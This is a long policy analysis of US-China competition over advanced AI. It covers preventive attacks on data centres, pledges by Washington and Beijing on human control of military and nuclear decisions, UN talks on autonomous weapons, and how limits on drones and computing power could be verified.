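In the first row, the leader fears being dominated but isn't sure that AGI would lead to this, and bombing could start a terrible war. Cyber sabotage is less likely to work, but its downsides are so small that it still looks worthwhile. In the last row, the leader fears losing a monopoly, which is less frightening than being dominated. But the leader has now seen what AGI can do and might expect it to help defend against retaliation, which would make attacking less dangerous.

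History gives some reason to doubt the last row. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and some Americans called for a preventive war to preserve that monopoly, but no president ordered one. The Soviet Union had a huge army in Europe, so attacking it would have meant heavy losses even without nuclear retaliation. A country with AGI would face a rival that already had nuclear weapons, and as Fearon argues, AGI probably couldn't remove the danger of nuclear retaliation.

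The table also shows how much the decision to attack depends on what leaders believe. If the leader in the first row became certain that AGI would bring domination, the expected benefit of bombing would rise to 50 and exceed the cost, even though nothing about the rival's programme had changed. The newsletter Import AI describes a dilemma this creates for people who advise governments. Leaders need to know how powerful AI could become, but convincing them of it may make them more willing to attack.

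In early 2026, leaders in neither country seemed to hold the beliefs most likely to lead to an attack. Mazarr found that American officials expected to stay ahead, while most Chinese experts saw the competition as gradual and thought that putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model. CNAS likewise reports that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but that, unlike in Silicon Valley, it isn't the main goal of China's AI community. China therefore has less reason to attack than its position behind the United States would suggest. This could change quickly if an American company announced a breakthrough that Chinese leaders thought they couldn't match.

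### Iran's attacks on data centres

In March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and a third in Bahrain, in retaliation for the American and Israeli attack on Iran. Balents (2026), in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready*, calls this the first deliberate physical attack on private data centres in military history. Iran's Revolutionary Guard then published a list of dozens more possible targets belonging to Microsoft, Google and other American companies.

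The attacks show that data centres are vulnerable to ordinary weapons. They are large, can't be moved, and need cooling and a great deal of electricity. But the sites in the Gulf were within easy reach of Iranian drones, while most American data centres are about 10,000 kilometres from China. To attack them, China would have to smuggle drones into the United States, as Ukraine did in Russia in Operation Spiderweb, or use weapons that might look like the start of a nuclear attack.

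China could also slow American AI by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips that American companies use, or by attacking the island's chip factories. Either would leave existing data centres running but make it very hard to build more, and would also hurt China's own economy. If Beijing came to fear American AGI, that could be another reason for a war over Taiwan.

Iran was attacking the property of an enemy's companies during a war, not trying to stop anyone from building AGI, and the United States and China might do the same to each other. *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war* (Ma, 2026) quotes a retired American general as saying that running short of computing power would be "catastrophic". Both militaries would therefore want to destroy the data centres that help the other choose targets. If those data centres were also used to train advanced AI,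 the country attacked might think its enemy was trying to cripple it permanently. China's DF-26 missile creates a similar problem because it can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads, so an attack on China's conventional forces could look like an attack on its nuclear ones.

### A think tank's report and Beijing's reply

*Superpowers and AGI*, which CNAS published in August 2026, brought the idea of bombing data centres to a much wider audience. Stokes assumes for the sake of argument that AGI is close or already exists, and asks what the United States could do if China were ahead. One option is to sabotage Chinese AGI with spies or hackers. He thinks cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", according to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. His reasoning, as the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg paraphrases it, is that countries already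 treat cyberattacks as normal to some extent.

Stokes calls missiles and bombs the "most dangerous" option and the one most likely to escalate. He points out that conventional weapons could destroy a data centre, but that bombing one would cross a line the two countries have never crossed. Dir.bg criticises him for not considering how China would probably respond. This is a serious gap because China's response would largely determine whether bombing made sense.

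CNAS recommends an exercise to work out at what point, and how, Washington might try to keep China from getting AGI. It also advises the US government to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China gets it first, and to set up diplomatic channels with China to discuss it. Strikes aren't among its recommendations, so TechRadar's headline, which has Stokes saying that the United States should bomb Chinese data centres, is misleading.

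Much of the Chinese coverage made the same mistake. The news site Guancha said that an American think tank had proposed attacking China's data centres and called the idea extremely reckless. Kankan News quoted a Shanghai AI researcher, Peng Jiahao, under a headline that blamed the talk of attacks on American desperation. It also reported that Stokes wanted the Pentagon and the National Security Agency to start working out what intelligence they would need for such a strike. That proposal goes beyond an academic exercise but is still far from a plan to attack.

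The state-run newspaper Global Times said that talk of using force against civilian infrastructure was "indistinguishable from terrorism". It noted that Kurt Campbell, later a senior White House official, had helped found CNAS, and warned that the report's most extreme ideas could become official policy. It asked what would happen if any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids could count as a strategic threat. It wrote that China "will not let this fantasy succeed".

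Global Times overstated part of its case. It quoted Stokes as wanting to work backwards from the science to the "policy implications" and treated this as an admission that he had set out to influence policy. He seems to have meant that officials should understand the technology before making decisions about it, as they once had to learn about nuclear weapons.

Still, Beijing has reason to worry about an exercise of this kind. Militaries use such exercises to learn which attacks would work and what those attacks would require. A Chinese official who read only CNAS's actual recommendations could sensibly conclude that China should hide its data centres or build them underground. If China did so, American intelligence would know less about its progress, and some Americans would take the secrecy as a sign that China was close to AGI.

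### Alternatives to threats

In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller describes three ways to discourage an attack on AI projects: protecting them, threatening to retaliate and reassuring the rival. Threats of retaliation work best against missile attacks, because everyone can see where the missiles came from. They work less well against sabotage, since the victim may not know who did it or even that it happened.

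Mazarr prefers reassurance and protection. He suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI development, and cooperate against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) used game models of the race and likewise found that shared dangers, such as misuse of AI, could create conditions for cooperation to limit its spread. Mazarr accepts that neither country trusts the other enough for promises alone to work. He also wants the United States to improve its intelligence on Chinese AI, keep investing enough not to fall far behind, and protect its data centres by hiding some, dispersing them and building in spare capacity. He calls this approach "Resilient Equilibrium".

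His plan rests on the view that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so neither country would face a single moment when it had to attack or lose everything. If he is wrong and one country suddenly pulls far ahead, a promise made when the two were roughly equal would be much harder to keep.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) relies even more on protection. In nuclear strategy, a force that can "ride out" an attack survives it and can still respond. Frelinger and Mueller want the American AI industry to be resilient in the same way, and the armed forces to be able to counter new AI-enabled weapons as they appear. Their strategy is meant to keep the United States from disaster whoever gets AGI first, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

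Protecting data centres could itself prompt an attack. A protected data centre can go on training better AI, whereas a missile in a Cold War silo didn't become more powerful over time. China might therefore decide that it would soon be unable to stop a well-defended American AI programme, and attack before the defences were finished. Protection would be more reassuring if both countries built their defences at about the same pace.

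The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues for developing AGI faster. She thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when each government knows that something important is coming but can't tell how close its rival is. Kreps assumes that this period could last 15 to 30 years, and she would shorten it through faster progress, provided that each side could see roughly what the other was doing. Governments could judge this from published test results, or from how much computing power and electricity AI projects use. She also hopes that AGI could calm crises by predicting how a rival would interpret a blockade or a military exercise.

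Much of the stability Kreps describes would come from openness rather than speed, and a race tends to make countries more secretive. She acknowledges that a country that reveals its progress may lose out if the other doesn't do the same. Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection, argues that competition already leads AI companies to take less care over safety. He expected AI to do almost all valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. On that timetable, the dangerous period would be short, but governments would have very little time to learn to judge each other's progress.

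## What have Washington and Beijing agreed so far?

Both governments have published statements that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and they have agreed to set up a channel to warn each other about serious AI incidents. The American side says the two presidents also agreed in November 2026 that AI should never carry out major military actions by itself, but neither government has put that promise in writing. None of these commitments limits the weapons either country can build.

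### From Geneva to Lima

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They probably didn't discuss nuclear launch decisions, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

The United States wanted China to promise that a human would always make decisions about using nuclear weapons. Washington had made this promise in 2022 with Britain and France. The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* (2024) suggests that this made the idea unattractive to Beijing, because China would be making a new commitment while the United States only repeated an old one.

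Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. China's official summary of the meeting included the same point. The White House also said both leaders wanted to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner".

The Lima statement is the pledge least open to dispute, since both governments published it, but it covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. If software wrongly reported an incoming attack and a leader had ten minutes to respond, the decision would still count as under human control, even if there was no time to check the report.

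### The dialogue and the incident channel

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, starting in Beijing in May. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said afterwards that the two governments had agreed to hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Both sides also announced a relationship of "strategic stability". *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares their accounts and concludes that they meant different things by the term. The White House emphasised practical deals, while Beijing presented a doctrine for the whole relationship.

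In September, after a three-day summit in Washington, the two governments said they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November. They also planned to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. China's one-page statement gave few details.

At the White House, President Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI's development "always under human control", as quoted in DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*. President Trump, by contrast, told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that a country in the lead had no reason to share what it knew.

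The White House also announced that the two leaders had agreed to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence". Two months later, Chinese state media still used "artificial intelligence" in their English reports. The difference is trivial, but it shows that an agreement announced in Washington doesn't always change what Beijing publishes.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the plans in more detail on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The channel would let each government alert the other directly to serious incidents. Nine days later, the two governments still had to settle how it would work, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

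Bessent set up the dialogue with China's vice premier, He Lifeng, and both men mainly handle economic policy. Their staff could pass on a warning about an AI agent breaking into banks, but would be less useful if two drones collided near Taiwan, because neither man commands forces.

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. Later in the interview, he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

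China's official summary of the meeting is much vaguer. In it, Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). He didn't mention weapons or military decisions in that sentence, and he was describing what the two countries should do, not something Trump had accepted.

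According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks contains the pledge that Bessent described. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) points out that China's foreign ministry also left the trade truce, rare earths and chip controls out of its readout. Its silence on military AI is therefore weak evidence that Bessent was wrong.

Bessent's account has some support. American diplomats at a United Nations conference in Geneva said that week that the presidents had discussed human control over autonomous weapons, according to a Guardian report relayed by Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*. But the diplomats worked for the same government as Bessent, and their statement doesn't show that the presidents promised anything. The presidents may have exchanged general remarks that Bessent then described as an agreement.

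Such differences over what was agreed caused several earlier informal deals between the two countries to collapse in 2025, according to The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in ‘Truly Great Meeting’* (2025).

### What would the pledge forbid?

Bessent's wordings have very different consequences. The table applies the broadest and the narrowest of them to four cases.

| Case | Humans involved in "any military decisions" | Humans involved in launching a "major military operation" |
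|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun fires by itself at incoming missiles | Forbidden | Allowed |
| One operator launches 96 drones, which then choose their own targets | Depends on whether launching them is enough involvement | Allowed |
| An officer approves 100 targets an hour that AI has recommended | Allowed | Allowed |
| Drones from both sides start a skirmish that nobody ordered | Forbidden | Depends on whether a skirmish is major |

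Neither government has said which actions count as major, how much human involvement is enough or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The number of weapons used would be a poor test of what is major, because an exchange of fire between a hundred cheap drones might kill nobody, while a single missile that destroyed an early-warning radar could look like the start of a nuclear attack.

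A low standard of human involvement would still permit most of what worries critics of military AI. People approved the strike on the school in Minab, for example. Under Bessent's narrowest wording, one general could order an invasion and leave every later decision to machines. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that governments need to define clearly which decisions must stay with humans.

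Defensive weapons are the hardest case, because no navy is likely to give up guns that automatically fire at incoming missiles. An exemption for defence would make the pledge more realistic but also create a large loophole. China could describe a swarm guarding its invasion fleet as defensive, and the United States could say the same of drones waiting to attack that fleet.

An outsider might never learn of a breach. Wreckage could show which drone sank a ship but not whether an operator had approved the attack. The best evidence would be in the attacker's records, which it would keep secret.

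### Proposals from Brookings and Tsinghua

Since October 2019, Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have brought American and Chinese specialists together for unofficial talks on some of these gaps. The participants can suggest ideas that their governments aren't ready to propose, but they can't commit their governments to them.

Even agreeing on vocabulary has been difficult. The two teams wrote separate lists of definitions so each could see what the other meant, according to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*. They still had no common glossary by October 2025. The Chinese side had begun to define "meaningful human control", but the American side didn't use the term, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025).

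In September 2026, Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* presented an American and a Chinese view of what the two governments could do next. The proposals include a hotline, a shared definition of human control, and limits on AI-initiated cyberattacks against nuclear command systems.

A limit on cyberattacks could ease each side's fear of losing control of its missiles in a crisis. But if the limit covered only attacks that AI starts, the victim would struggle to tell whether an attack had broken it, because the malicious program would look the same whether a person or a machine had put it there. A ban on all interference with nuclear command would be clearer, though both militaries would probably be reluctant to give up spying on its networks.

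A shared definition looks like the most useful of the three, because the Shenzhen pledge means very little without one.

### Hotlines that nobody answered

The two countries have several hotlines, including one between their presidents since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008. Kurt Campbell, President Biden's chief adviser on Asia at the time, said in 2021 that the few times Washington had used a hotline to Beijing, it had rung for hours in an empty room.

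In April 2001, after the collision near Hainan, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach someone in Beijing with the authority to talk. In August 2022, China cut off talks between senior commanders to protest a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives. In February 2023, American forces shot down a Chinese balloon that Washington said was used for spying. Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who refused.

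These failures had more to do with Chinese policy than with the equipment. Chinese officers usually can't discuss an incident until their leaders have decided what to say about it. Beijing has also withheld military talks when it objected to American behaviour. Some Chinese officials have compared crisis hotlines to seat belts for speeding drivers, because they think the hotlines would encourage American sailors and pilots to take more risks near China.

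Communication between the US and Chinese militaries has improved somewhat. In November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to restore military talks, and in September 2024 Admiral Paparo spoke by video with a Chinese theatre commander. In 2026, Xi called for regular communication between the two militaries.

A call that took hours to get through would not stop a drone clash that lasted minutes, but it might prevent a second one. The other side would also have to believe the caller. If American drones sank a Chinese ship through a software fault, Washington would say it was an accident, but a government that had attacked deliberately might say the same. Regular calls about small incidents could help officers on each side learn when to trust the other, but they would have to begin before a crisis.

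### Nuclear talks without a treaty

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. It had capped the long-range warheads each country could deploy and allowed inspectors to check. China was never a party and says the United States and Russia should first make large cuts to their much bigger arsenals. Trump wants a new agreement that includes China, according to AP's *Nuclear Arms and Ending Wars in Iran and Ukraine Top the Agenda*.

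Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, discussed nuclear arms in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the first summit of the three countries' leaders. The White House said they had reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised talks on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but announced no limits on their own arsenals. Xi proposed a crisis communication mechanism for all three countries, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*.

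Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association told AP that the world needed "more than diplomatic theater". The summit could still matter if it leads to regular talks, since China has long resisted negotiating over its nuclear weapons. For now, no treaty limits the nuclear arsenal of any of the three countries, and every year they have less experience of inspecting each other's weapons to draw on.

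### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

In 2021, the United States, Russia, India and Israel were mainly responsible for blocking negotiations on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). Washington wanted a voluntary code of conduct instead. China supported new law, but only on the use of these weapons, as it had in 2018.

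The American position has since hardened. In 2023, the United States voted for a General Assembly resolution on the dangers of autonomous weapons, while China abstained. In October 2026, 163 countries supported a resolution calling for negotiations on rules for such weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and China was one of nine countries to abstain, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a French researcher quoted in the same article, calls China's position a "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

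The United States also voted against a December 2025 resolution that demanded human control over nuclear command systems, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China was not among the nine countries that did so. The resolution went further than the Lima statement because it covered command and communications systems as a whole, while Biden and Xi had spoken only of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The American vote may therefore not be a retreat from that statement, although it looks like one. Britain and France also voted against the resolution, although they had made the same promise as the United States in 2022.

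In September 2026, the parties to the convention agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, then proposed that the convention's review conference in November launch negotiations on binding rules. The United States proposed spending five years on a non-binding document. Russia held up the conference on its first day by objecting to the presence of observers.

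The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. Government experts have two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The United States and China both agreed to this, as the consensus rule required. China had indicated it was open to a new protocol. American diplomats resisted a binding treaty but, unlike the Russians, looked for wording everyone could accept, according to Antena 3.

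Countries that want a ban could write a treaty elsewhere, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions. But neither the United States nor China joined those treaties, and they probably wouldn't join this one. Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, thinks a global convention on military AI is unrealistic for now. He would like the United States and China to agree not to cross certain technical thresholds, which scientists would define (Yang, 2026, *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*).

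### Can an unverified pledge help?

The Lima statement may be useful even without inspections, because no president wants a machine to start a nuclear war and neither side would gain by breaking the promise. It gives officers and lawyers in both countries a reason to object if someone proposes automating a launch. It might also make each government a little less afraid of the other's nuclear forces.

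Countries have sometimes disarmed without verification. In the autumn of 1991, Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each pledged to withdraw or destroy thousands of short-range nuclear weapons. They signed no treaty and arranged no inspections, but both countries made large cuts. The circumstances were unusually favourable, because the Soviet Union was collapsing and both leaders wanted those weapons under safer control. American officials later accused Russia of not keeping all its promises.

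Regular meetings may matter more than the pledges. A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* considers the start of institution-building one of the May summit's most important and least noticed results. Officials who meet regularly could eventually agree on what "major" means and would know whom to call after an accident.

The case against the Shenzhen pledge is that it seems to restrain both militaries but hardly does. Under its narrowest wording, they could keep their current rules and build everything they have planned. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese political scientist, thinks Xi's aim at the 2026 summits was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking". Trump has also made clear that he doesn't want to slow down.

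A vague promise can also make relations worse. In 2015, Xi said at the White House that China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. By 2018, China had put missiles on several of its outposts there. American officials accused Xi of breaking his word, and Beijing said it had only installed defences on its own territory. The Shenzhen pledge could lead to a similar quarrel if the United States discovered a Chinese swarm that chose its own targets. China could say that the swarm was defensive, or that Xi had never made the promise.

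The temptation to break the pledge would also be much stronger than with nuclear launches. If jamming cut the links between drones and their operators, a side that let its drones continue alone could beat a side that called its drones back. Neither government could be confident that its rival would show restraint. A short joint text could at least establish whether Xi agreed to what Bessent described, and writing one wouldn't require inspectors.

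## Could limits on military AI be verified?

Inspectors could probably check where the two countries keep large drones and, after a few years of work, what their biggest data centres compute. They would find it very hard to check whether a person approved a strike, and could learn almost nothing about AI in nuclear command. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* points out that the AI channels Washington and Beijing have agreed on so far include no *verification*, meaning ways for each side to check that the other is complying.

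### What inspectors counted in the Cold War

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty was fairly easy to check because it banned a whole class of missiles, so finding even one would have proved a breach. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged lists of their missiles, visited each other's bases and watched each other destroy almost 2,700 missiles by 1991.

A Soviet plant at Votkinsk was harder to check because it still made a permitted missile whose first stage looked much like that of a banned one. American inspectors lived beside the plant for years, measured the vehicles that left it and X-rayed some of the cargo. They could look inside a missile's canister up to eight times a year.

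START, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, limited long-range nuclear weapons without banning them, so the two countries had to agree on how to count warheads. Nobody can see from outside how many warheads a missile carries, so negotiators gave each type of missile a number and counted every missile of that type as carrying that many. Under its successor, New START, each country declared the number of warheads on each missile and accepted up to 18 inspections a year. The inspectors chose a missile, and its crew showed them the warheads under covers so that they could count them without learning about their design.

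Between visits, both countries did much of their checking by satellite. They promised not to interfere with each other's satellites, and under START each could ask the other to park mobile launchers in the open to be counted from space.

The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe (CFE) capped the number of tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery pieces, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. Some support vehicles looked just like troop carriers, so inspectors could check inside that they had no room for an infantry squad. But before signing the treaty, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, where the limits didn't apply.

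Inspections under the INF treaty ended in 2001, and the United States later accused Russia of building a banned cruise missile. According to American intelligence, Russia made the missile look legal by testing it at long range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty could allow, and then at short range from a mobile one. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

Deciding how much checking is enough is partly a political question. In early 1963, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) notes that neither number came from a technical calculation. The treaty the two countries signed later that year allowed underground tests, because instruments couldn't always distinguish them from earthquakes.

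### The same drone with different software

A software update could turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous weapon without any change to its camera, motors or explosives. An inspector who examined the drone couldn't be sure how it would operate even a day later.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) call this the "software update problem" in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report. A ban on updates would solve it, but armies that have to keep up with enemy jamming would probably not accept one.

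Inspectors could look at the hardware instead. They might confirm that a drone's computer has no connection to the trigger, or that it is too weak to choose targets. Both tests have loopholes. An automated control station could send the order to fire by radio, though jamming might block it. More efficient software might also let a chip choose targets even if it was too weak to do so when inspected.

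To verify limits on a weapon's AI, inspectors would have to open up the weapon, and almost any detail of its design could help an enemy defeat it. Harack and colleagues therefore rate the verifiability of rules on AI weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of serious effort, though they are much more optimistic about data centres.

### Why look-alike technology is hard to limit

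*Dual Use Deception* (2023), by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, explains why some technologies are harder to limit than others. They consider how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors have to examine a weapon more closely if it looks like a civilian product, and when the technology is widely used, a close examination exposes many secrets unrelated to the agreement.

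When both problems occur together, there may be no inspection that reveals enough to one side without revealing too much about the other. Limits on missile silos are easy to verify because satellites can see the silos and they have only one purpose. Limits on biological weapons are hard to verify. As Daley points out, a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant around it may be full of trade secrets.

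In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in this "dead zone" for arms control. They propose making military AI easier to recognise by giving it distinct hardware or a watermark that others can check. An "AI cartel" of leading countries and companies would enforce the standards. This could help countries that want to show they are complying. But a country that cheats could leave off the watermark, so inspectors would still need a way to find unmarked systems.

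Military AI is also too broad a category for a single answer about verification. It includes both combat drones the size of a small jet and programs that analyse radar signals, which would require very different inspections.

### Counting drones

Large combat drones are a good candidate for limits. The Fury, for example, has no civilian use, and Anduril makes it in small numbers. Inspectors could tag each aircraft and check the tags against a declared list. An untagged aircraft would be evidence of cheating, and satellites might spot one parked outside. Inspections would mostly risk exposing secrets about air bases, which inspectors also visited under the CFE treaty. Vaynman and Volpe's theory predicts that such a limit could work.

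Small drones are widely used, and military ones are hard to distinguish from civilian ones because they share motors, batteries and sometimes whole airframes with the drones that farmers and film crews fly. Hundreds can fit in a shipping container. A country that could make 400,000 a month, as Ukraine did in 2025, could break a limit of 100,000 with about a week of secret production. To check such a limit, inspectors would have to search military depots and civilian warehouses all over the country.

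Counting launchers would be easier than counting drones. Each truck in China's Atlas system carries 48 drones, so a START-style rule could count every truck as 48 drones, even when empty. China could get around the rule by launching drones from ordinary trucks, as Ukraine did in Operation Spiderweb. A list of launcher positions would also help an enemy plan a first strike. START let mobile missiles leave their small declared bases to disperse, and a similar rule could let Atlas trucks do the same.

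A limit on range would require inspectors to examine fuel tanks and batteries or watch test flights. A country can arrange its tests to mislead, as the dispute over Russia's cruise missile shows. It could also extend a drone's range by replacing part of the warhead with a larger battery. The limit would be easier to check if it left a wide gap between permitted and banned drones. Extending a drone's range from 20 kilometres to 300 would require an obvious redesign, but extending it from 280 to 300 might need only a little more fuel.

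### Watching the factory gate

Inspectors could watch the Fury factory much as Americans watched Votkinsk. They would stay at the gate and count finished aircraft, which would reveal the production rate but very little about how the drones worked. The company would need a second, secret plant to cheat. If it bought 200 engines and declared 50 aircraft, inspectors would have reason to look for such a plant.

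This method would fail for small drones if they came from hundreds of workshops, as in Ukraine. Inspectors could try to follow the supply of parts, but Chinese factories also supply motors and batteries for civilian drones worldwide. It would be better to count warheads and fuses because civilians don't need them, but an army that disclosed how many it had bought would also show how long it could fight.

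Automation could make limits easier to verify if it moved production from workshops into a few large plants, but containerised factories like Machina's would make verification harder.

### Keeping weapons at a distance

An agreement might bar Atlas trucks from the Chinese coast opposite Taiwan and long-range attack drones from American bases on Okinawa. Inspectors wouldn't need to know what software a launcher used, because any launcher inside the zone would violate the agreement. This would avoid much of the difficulty that Vaynman and Volpe describe. Satellites could watch for large launchers, and inspectors could visit suspicious sites at short notice.

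Countries have allowed inspections in such sensitive places before. Under the INF treaty, Soviet inspectors visited American missile bases in five Western European countries, with those countries' consent. In a 1997 agreement, China accepted limits and inspections along its borders with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan. Inspections on Okinawa would similarly need Japan's consent, and Chinese officers would see the layout of an important air base.

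A country could cheat by hiding launchers in warehouses, or it could wait for a crisis and then move them into the zone. A truck at 60 kilometres an hour could cross a 500-kilometre zone in just over eight hours. Satellites might detect a large movement in time, but the warning would be short. A jet-powered drone could cross the same distance in less than an hour, so keeping its base outside the zone would help only a little. Small drones in containers could enter the zone unnoticed.

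### Did a person approve the strike?

An autonomous drone and a remotely piloted one can look identical even during an attack. Vaynman and Volpe's argument applies only loosely to this case, because the inspector would have to distinguish two military uses from each other rather than a military use from a civilian one.

Harack and colleagues discuss a 2013 proposal by the physicists Marc Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann for making a military's records of its own strikes more trustworthy. The weapon or its control station would record what the operator saw, what they ordered and when. Software would then turn the record into a short string of characters called a *cryptographic commitment*. The string doesn't reveal the record, but anyone who later sees the record can test whether it still matches the string.

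The military would send the string to the other country at once and keep the record. If a drone sank a ship, neutral experts could later ask for the record and check that nobody had changed it. Each country could combine the strings from all its drones into one daily message, so its rival wouldn't learn how many were flying. It might also delay releasing records until after a war.

A sealed log can prove that a record hasn't been changed, but not that it was true when the military made it. For example, a program could enter an approval in an officer's name. Even an accurate log wouldn't show how carefully the officer had thought. If an officer approved 96 targets in 96 seconds, the times would suggest that the approvals were hasty, but that would be a breach only under an agreed definition of human control.

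Inspectors could also examine wreckage after an incident. Harack and colleagues describe hardware that would let inspectors identify a drone's software without being able to copy it. They know of no such hardware today and think it might take several years to develop, if it is possible at all. Attack drones often destroy themselves when they hit a target, and the owner could claim that someone had tampered with any remains.

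Militaries would have a strong reason to refuse to share the logs, which would expose their sensors, tactics and mistakes. A neutral computer could check the logs without showing them to foreign officers, but someone would first have to turn a phrase like "human control" into precise tests. Logs are therefore likely to be more useful to a country trying to prove that a strike was an accident than to inspectors trying to detect cheating.

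### AI in nuclear command

Even the Lima promise of human control over nuclear launches would be hard to verify, because an inspector would want to see that no computer could send a launch order by itself. A government could demonstrate a switch that only a person can turn, but it would struggle to prove that there was no other way to send the order.

The inspector would have to trace the whole network to be sure, and would then also know how to cut it. Inspecting the launch system also wouldn't show whether AI had shaped the warning that leaders received. Outsiders would probably learn of a breach only from a spy, a defector or an accident.

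A nuclear command network is clearly not a civilian system, so secrecy is almost the only reason it is hard to inspect. A technology can therefore be almost impossible to inspect even if it has no civilian counterpart. Vaynman and Volpe's theory can explain this, since they consider how closely a technology is connected to the rest of the military as well as to the economy.

### What random inspections can catch

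Inspectors rarely have time to visit every site. Suppose a country declares 200 drone depots and five of them are breaking the rules. If inspectors visit 20 at random, the chance that they miss all five is

(195/200) × (194/199) × … × (176/181) ≈ 0.59

Inspectors have a 41 percent chance of catching at least one of the five depots where the limits are being broken. If they make four independent rounds of visits in a year and the violations continue at the same five depots, the chance rises to 1 − 0.59⁴, or about 88 percent. A government willing to accept a 41 percent risk of discovery might not accept an 88 percent risk.

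The calculation assumes that inspectors always recognise a breach, which is reasonable for an extra launcher but not for altered software. If they recognised only half of the breaches they visited, four rounds would have about a 64 percent chance of catching at least one.

If the five depots were left off the list, inspectors who visited only declared sites would not find them, whether they made four rounds of visits or 40. The CFE treaty let inspectors ask to see unlisted sites, but they first needed a reason to suspect a particular area. The difficulty of finding hidden sites is also the main weakness in plans to limit the computing power used for AI.

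### Finding the data centres

Compute, the chips and computing power used to train and run AI, is easier to find than software because it is physical. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a limit on training compute in place of a limit on dangerous AI, because researchers can't yet define precisely which systems are dangerous. This works better for the largest general-purpose models than for weapons, because software that lets a drone recognise a tank may need little compute to train and has to run on a chip small enough for the drone to carry.

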